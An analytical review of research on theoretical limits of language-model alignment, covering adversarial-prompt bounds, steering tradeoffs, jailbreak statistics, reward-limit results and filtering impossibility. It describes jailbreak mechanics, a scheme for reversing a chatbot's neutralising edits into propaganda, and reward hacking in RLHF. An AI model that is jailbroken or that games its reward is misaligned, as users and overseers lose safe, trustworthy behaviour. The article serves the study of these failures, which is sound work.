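The formatting of the prompts is a bigger problem. In the first experiment, the bad model had learned to write its statements one after another, separated by line breaks. The chat model continued to behave well when given these prompts, which is why it could serve as the well-behaved component. In the second experiment, the statements were separated by the markers that divide the user's turns from the assistant's in Llama's chat format, and the chat model behaved badly. The researchers chose each format for its effect, as they acknowledge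 in their appendix. Both results fit the theory if the chat model contains a component that writes bad statements with turn markers and none, or a much rarer one, that writes them with line breaks. But the theory doesn't predict this, and there is another possible explanation. Turn markers can make a bad statement look like something the assistant has already said, and a model may give special weight to its own earlier replies.

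The samples were also small. Each divergence is averaged over ten sampled sequences, the variance comes from 30, and all the models belong to the LLaMA family. Fitting α and β also assumes the mixture they are meant to describe. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that their curve is an upper bound that may not be tight, and that real behavior is harder to score than their framework assumes. They leave to future work whether real models decompose as the theory requires. Yet in the same discussion section they write that an adversarial prompt or conversation can reverse any realistic alignment of a model with fixed weights, which would follow only if real models do decompose that way.

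### Why separable representations are not a mixture

They offer one more argument that real models are mixtures, based on the models' internal representations. These are the lists of numbers into which a model converts a text before predicting the next token. For each of 100 behaviors, they fed good and bad statements to LLaMA models and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two using the last token's representation. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 95.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 95.6% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

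So the models encode the difference between kind and unkind statements when they read them. But the theorem is about what models write, and a model that could recognize bad statements perfectly might use that ability to refuse every time.

Wolf and colleagues try to close the gap in an appendix. They write a representation as the sum of a good part and a bad part and follow both to the output, where the model applies the softmax function. Softmax exponentiates each token's score and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The exponential of a sum is a product, so softmax multiplies the effects of the two parts, whereas a mixture adds them. Wolf and colleagues therefore expand the exponential as an infinite series and assign the terms that involve only the bad part to P₋ and the rest to P₊.

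This construction is technically flawed because it can produce negative probabilities. If the bad part contributes a score of x to some token, the terms assigned to P₋ add up to e^x − 1, which is negative whenever x is negative. Adding the same constant to every token's score can make all the terms positive without changing the model's output, but α then depends on the arbitrary choice of constant.

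Even a sound version would split only the distribution of a single next token, and any such distribution can be split, including that of the model that ignores its prompt. The theorem requires one hidden choice that governs the whole text, and the distribution of one token cannot show whether such a choice exists.

### Whether alignment training sharpens the difference

The conjecture that RLHF lowers α but raises β is based on a comparison of the chat model with the pretrained Llama 2 13B, the same model before alignment training. Wolf and colleagues also gave the pretrained model prompts from a bad model and estimated its β at 1 to 2. For both behaviors, the estimate for the chat model was about five times as high.

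Two things besides RLHF could explain the gap. First, the pretrained model received prompts with line breaks, while the chat model received prompts with turn markers, which mean nothing to a model without chat training. Second, β was estimated from the slope of a curve that cannot go below zero. A pretrained model writes disagreeable statements fairly readily, so its curve starts lower and cannot fall as far. The steeper slope after RLHF could just reflect a higher starting point, which means a smaller α. A cleaner test would use the same prompt format throughout and track both α and β during RLHF.

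Even if β rises, the aligned model is not necessarily easier to attack. The turning point comes sooner only if β grows by a larger factor than log 1/α does. If both grow fivefold, it does not change. In the experiments, the pretrained model produced bad replies after a single sentence, while the chat model took longer prompts to do so.

The paper also suggests that the conjecture might explain Perez and colleagues' finding that more RLHF makes some undesired behaviors more common. But that finding is about models' answers to ordinary questions. In the framework, a rise in undesired answers to such questions would mainly reflect an increase in α.

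In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, Robert West and Roland Aydin generalize the conjecture. They argue that the better developers align a model, the easier they may make it for others to misalign it. They reason that a model has to represent bad behavior to avoid it, and that the more cleanly training separates good from bad, the easier it becomes to reverse that distinction without changing anything else.

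The column takes both its theoretical and its empirical evidence on adversarial prompts from Wolf and colleagues, so it doesn't independently support the fivefold difference. It also repeats the stronger reading of the theorem, that a long enough prompt can amplify any remaining trace of misalignment without limit.

In the column's most original example, West and Aydin asked ChatGPT to rewrite a neutral sentence about the invasion of Ukraine so that it justified the invasion, and ChatGPT refused. When they asked it to remove the justification from a slanted sentence, it complied. Without any prompt attack on the model, an adversary could collect many such pairs of slanted and neutral sentences and train a second model to make the edit in reverse, turning the chatbot's careful answers into propaganda. A better-aligned chatbot would supply better pairs. The scheme is plausible, but the column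 reports no test of it, and it relies in large part on skill at rewriting, which a capable model would have with or without alignment training.

Roger's experiment offers some indirect evidence that penalizing a text can teach a model to produce it. Roger first trained Pythia-160M, a small research model, to give a very low probability to 2,560 random passwords whenever they followed the word "regular". Each password had 16 tokens, each drawn from 26 possibilities. He then trained the model to write 95% of the passwords after the word "reverse". The model had only ever been trained to avoid the other 5%, but after "reverse" it gave each of their tokens a probability of about 4.3%, which is 13% higher than the 3.8% expected by chance.

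One commenter on the forum post took this to mean that a penalty teaches a model a list of things to avoid, and that a prompt might then point to the whole list at once, which is close to what the conjecture requires. But Roger said explicitly that the result does not support the Waluigi effect, and noted that most jailbreaks bring out material the model could already write before any penalty. The result also appeared in only some of the Pythia models, and it vanished when Roger left out the two prefix words or let the whole network change during the penalty phase.

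## Steering, filtering and other results on the limits of alignment

The 2023 theorem concerns a model with fixed weights that a user can influence only through text. Developers can also alter a model's internal computations, screen its prompts or block its replies while it runs, but the theorem covers none of these. Wolf and colleagues left internal changes out of their analysis because the methods were new and their effect on usefulness was unknown, but they ended the paper by recommending such changes. Four of the five authors, including Levine, then studied them.

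### What steering gains and costs

Steering adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to a model's internal representation of the text at some of its layers. To find the vector for a behavior, researchers give the model pairs of texts, one showing the good side of the behavior and the other the bad. They subtract one text's representation from the other's and take the direction that accounts for most of the difference. They multiply the vector by a strength r before adding it, and a negative r pushes the model the opposite way.

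Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, asked how alignment and helpfulness change with r. They measured alignment by the behavior expectation, as in their 2023 paper, but scored each reply as either +1 or −1. They defined helpfulness as the probability that the model correctly answers a question unrelated to the behavior. The main theorems cover single-token answers, and an appendix extends them to longer ones.

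The alignment result needs two assumptions. The change in the last layer's representation must grow in proportion to r, and it must raise the score of every good answer, relative to every bad one, by at least some margin. Let m be the margin gained per unit of strength. Because softmax exponentiates these scores, steering multiplies the odds of a good answer by at least e^(mr). If B₀ is the behavior expectation without steering, then

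B ≥ tanh(mr/2 + arctanh B₀)

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to +1 and arctanh is its inverse. (The paper's main text omits the division by 2, but the proof includes it.) For a model that gives both good and bad answers fairly often, the curve at first rises almost in a straight line. For a model that almost always behaves badly, it stays flat until r is large.

The helpfulness result assumes that the steering vector has nothing to do with which answer to an unrelated question is right, so it adds random noise to the scores of the likeliest answers. The noise favors the right answer as often as a wrong one. Over many questions, the effects proportional to r therefore cancel, and the main effect that remains is proportional to r². The formal bound is

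P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × c × (1 + k²r²/2))

where P₀ is the probability without steering, k reflects the amount of noise per unit of strength, and c is a constant no greater than ½. The bound holds with probability 1 − 2/T, where T is the number of likely answers, so with ten such answers it holds 80% of the time. At very high strengths the model can only guess, which gives an average of at most 25% on four-choice questions.

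The table shows an example with m = 1 and k = 0.5, for a model that starts with a behavior expectation of −0.5 and answers 60% of unrelated questions correctly. The last column sets c to 1, so that the curve starts at the model's actual accuracy.

| Strength r | Odds, good to bad | Behavior expectation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 to 1 | −0.50 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.91 to 1 | −0.05 | 57% |
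| 2.5 | 4.1 to 1 | +0.60 | 46% |
| 5 | 49 to 1 | +0.96 | 27% |

Raising the steering strength from 0 to 1 adds 0.45 to the behavior expectation and lowers accuracy by 3 percentage points. Raising it from 2.5 to 5 adds only 0.36 and lowers accuracy by 19 points. Steering is therefore worthwhile only at low strength. Developers have to find where it stops being worthwhile by measuring behavior expectation and accuracy at different strengths on their own model, since m and k differ several-fold between models and behaviors.

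However, the two theorems do not quite prove that gentle steering reduces helpfulness only slightly. That would require a lower bound on helpfulness, and the theorems give a lower bound on alignment and an upper bound on helpfulness. The upper bound is also loose. With c = ¼, it starts at 86% for the model in the table, whose actual accuracy is 60%. The case for gentle steering rests on the cancellation argument and on experiments.

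Wolf and colleagues steered the pretrained Llama 2 13B toward refusing harmful instructions and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat version in the opposite direction. They built each steering vector from 128 pairs of texts and tested it on 100 instructions or statements. A steering strength of 2.5 was enough to reverse the sign of the behavior expectation in every case. They then gave the steered models 100 multiple-choice questions in each of three subjects (international law, medical genetics and high-school computer science), and also gave the chat model programming problems. Performance peaked near zero strength and fell along a roughly parabolic curve. They judged the loss at 2.5 to be modest. They also ran tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

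The shapes of the curves match the theory better than the constants do. Direct measurements of the noise put k between 0.1 and 0.4, and fitting the helpfulness curves gave 0.33 to 0.66, which is reasonably close. For m, the direct estimate was 0.1 to 0.4, but the fit gave 0.5 to 3. This gap doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum, but nobody could have predicted the useful strength from the direct measurement.

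The S-shaped curve for harmful instructions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula describes a gradual change for a single prompt. In that test the model always chose its most likely next token, so its response to any one instruction switched abruptly at some strength. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the smooth curve came from averaging over instructions that switched at different strengths.

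### Whether steering escapes the 2023 theorem

Wolf and colleagues conclude that steering offers a guarantee that aligning prompts cannot. For any adversarial prompt, some steering strength brings the behavior expectation as close to +1 as desired. But the developer has to choose that strength after seeing the prompt, and a more effective prompt requires more of it. With m = 1, raising the behavior expectation to +0.9 takes a strength of 4.0 if the prompt has lowered it to −0.5, and 8.2 if it has been lowered to −0.99. At 8.2, the model in the table could only guess on unrelated questions. The formal corollary does not account for this, because it sets one strength for all prompts that push the behavior expectation below some level γ, and that strength is enough only for a prompt that pushes it exactly to γ.

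If the developer fixes the steering strength in advance, steering loses most of its advantage over a frozen model. Adding the same vector to every computation has the same effect as changing some of the model's weights once, which produces another fixed model. The 2023 theorem applies to that model if it still contains a persistently ill-behaved component. Steering could remove such a component, but only if the margin assumption holds after every prompt.

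That assumption is hard to satisfy. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version of the guarantee in which steering pushes a few bad answers the wrong way. This version holds only up to a maximum steering strength, because stronger steering also makes those answers more likely. A sufficiently effective adversarial prompt could require stronger steering than that maximum.

Wolf and colleagues tested steering only on plain requests, not on adversarial prompts. They cite Andy Zou and colleagues, who used steering to cut the success rate of attacks from 50% to less than 15%. This makes steering a useful defense, though well short of a guarantee. Wolf and colleagues also expect ordinary fine-tuning to preserve helpfulness better, because it makes many small changes to several behaviors at once, whereas steering makes one large change. However, developers can adjust steering while the model runs, which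 is an advantage over fine-tuning.

### A statistical argument for jailbreaks

In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) reached a conclusion similar to the 2023 theorem's without assuming that the model contains a persistent bad component. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the wording that asks for it. The attacker may change only the query. They treat the model's output as a probability distribution over whole replies and count an attack as successful if the harmful replies have a combined probability of at least p. This threshold can be small, because an attacker who asks about 1/p times can expect one harmful reply.

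Their argument has three main premises. The concept alone determines which replies make sense. Alignment training makes harmful replies less likely but leaves them possible. Rewording the query lets the attacker move the output distribution a distance ε toward the region where attacks succeed.

Some of the distributions the model could have over these replies lie more than ε from the harmful region, so an attack that starts from them cannot succeed. Let V be the share of all possible distributions that are this safe. V is tiny when a concept has many possible harmful replies. Su and colleagues prove that an attack succeeds with probability at least about 1 − gV, where g measures how much more often training produces these safe distributions than a uniformly random choice would.

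The weak point is g. If training always produced a very safe distribution, g would be at least 1/V and the bound would be zero or negative, and therefore uninformative. If training chose distributions at random, the small size of the safe region would make a safe result unlikely, but alignment training is meant to favor that region. The theorem shows how strongly training must favor it, but does not show that training fails to do so.

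The result gives the 2023 theorem some independent support, but Su and colleagues take the distance ε as given, whereas Wolf and colleagues derive how far a prompt can move a mixture. For a model that ignores the wording of its prompt, ε is zero, and rewording the prompt does not help an attacker. Su and colleagues also prove that a model which fits its pretraining data well will reproduce the harmful replies in that data, if harmful prompts are not too rare there. This supports the less controversial part of the 2023 premises, that pretraining leaves bad behavior in the model.

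Their analysis also led to a modest improvement in training. RLHF usually includes a penalty, measured by KL divergence, for moving too far from the original model, so that the model keeps its general abilities. For a harmful prompt, this penalty also keeps the new model close to the original model's harmful replies. Su and colleagues instead measured the penalty against the original model's replies to a safer version of the prompt. In tests with a common variant of RLHF, the change cut the average success rate of attacks from 42.0% to 37.0% on one benchmark and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another. The score for general helpfulness fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

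### A limit on average reward

The same penalty underlies a result with a title very close to that of the 2023 paper. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, studied training that maximizes

average reward − λ × KL(aligned model, original model)

where the reward is a numerical score for each reply and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers already knew the ideal solution, which multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. That factor is never zero, so every reply the original model could give remains possible. This agrees with Su and colleagues' diagnosis. It falls short of the 2023 premise, which requires a persistently ill-behaved component.

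What Monteiro Paes and colleagues add is the exact gain in average reward under the ideal solution:

gain = λ × [KL(aligned, original) + KL(original, aligned)]

The proof starts from the ideal solution, where the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities equals reward/λ minus a constant. Averaging this over the aligned model's replies gives one KL divergence, and averaging it over the original model's replies gives the negative of the other. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the constant and shows that the gain in average reward, divided by λ, equals the sum of the two divergences. For example, if λ = 1 and the original model gives a good reply (reward 1) half the time and a bad one (reward 0) otherwise, the aligned model gives the good reply 73.1% of the time. Average reward rises by 0.231, which is the sum of the two divergences, 0.111 and 0.120.

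The gain can also be written as a covariance under the original model, so researchers can estimate it before any training. Fewer than 1,000 sampled replies per prompt were usually enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues plotted the best possible reward against KL divergence for two tasks: summarizing Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and answering provocative prompts safely with a 7-billion-parameter one. Best-of-n sampling, with n up to 10,000, came close to this curve throughout. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, stayed well below it even after an extensive search for good settings.

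Here "limit" means the most reward that any method can obtain, on average over a given set of prompts, for a given amount of change to the model. The calculation includes no adversary, and a method can reach the limit. In the 2023 paper, the limit is a failure that some prompt will cause even in a model with excellent average behavior. A model could therefore obtain the most reward possible for its amount of change and still be easy to jailbreak, so the newer result neither supports nor weakens the older one.

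This also explains how best-of-n can be nearly optimal in one paper and inadequate in the other. Choosing among n replies makes any particular reply at most n times as likely as before. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore at most log n, and best-of-n adds only log n to the evidence that an adversarial prompt must supply in the 2023 bound.

Another weakness is that the reward in RLHF is only a model's prediction. Its errors enter the solution through e^(error/λ), so a smaller penalty weight λ magnifies them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use this to explain reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward while the true quality falls. Averaging several reward models reduces the problem, but their proof requires the errors to cancel on average, and a bias shared by all the models would remain.

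### Filters weaker than the model

A filter is a separate program that checks prompts before they reach the model, or replies before they reach the user. In the 2023 framework, filtering prompts looks promising because a filter that could calculate a prompt's probability under both components would have the same evidence as the model.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, showed that a filter with less computing power than the model it screens may be unable to judge what is harmful. Their proof assumes that two cryptographic tools exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and time-lock puzzles are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel. An earlier version of the paper (2025) was titled *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*.

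Ball and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts with the following two properties. The adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful replies, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish them from the innocent ones. The attacker and the model need no shared secret. A related theorem covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, if a sufficiently robust method of watermarking text exists.

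Ball and colleagues' theorem on filtering replies states that some models produce harmful replies that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The theorem applies only where judging harm is itself very hard, as with a complex business plan whose damage appears years later. They note that a filter on replies is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize.

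These worst-case results show that for some models, built specifically for the proof, no fast prompt filter works. This matters more to a regulator who wants one external filter for every model, including those the regulator cannot inspect, than to a developer who knows the model and can train a filter for it. Ball and colleagues go further in their conclusion, writing that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. The theorems don't establish this for ordinary models, but they give a reason to distrust a filter much weaker than the model it protects.

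The filtering results do not depend on the 2023 theorem, since they require neither a mixture nor an ill-behaved component. They rule out one way around the theorem, but only in the worst case. They also reverse the LessWrong commenter's comparison with passwords, because the defender, rather than the attacker, faces the hard computation.

Deployed safeguards have improved, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that the institute's testers found vulnerabilities in every system they examined. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, reported that two of four leading models had withstood every attack it ran, and that the estimated cost of reliably defeating the safeguards varied more than a hundredfold among the four.
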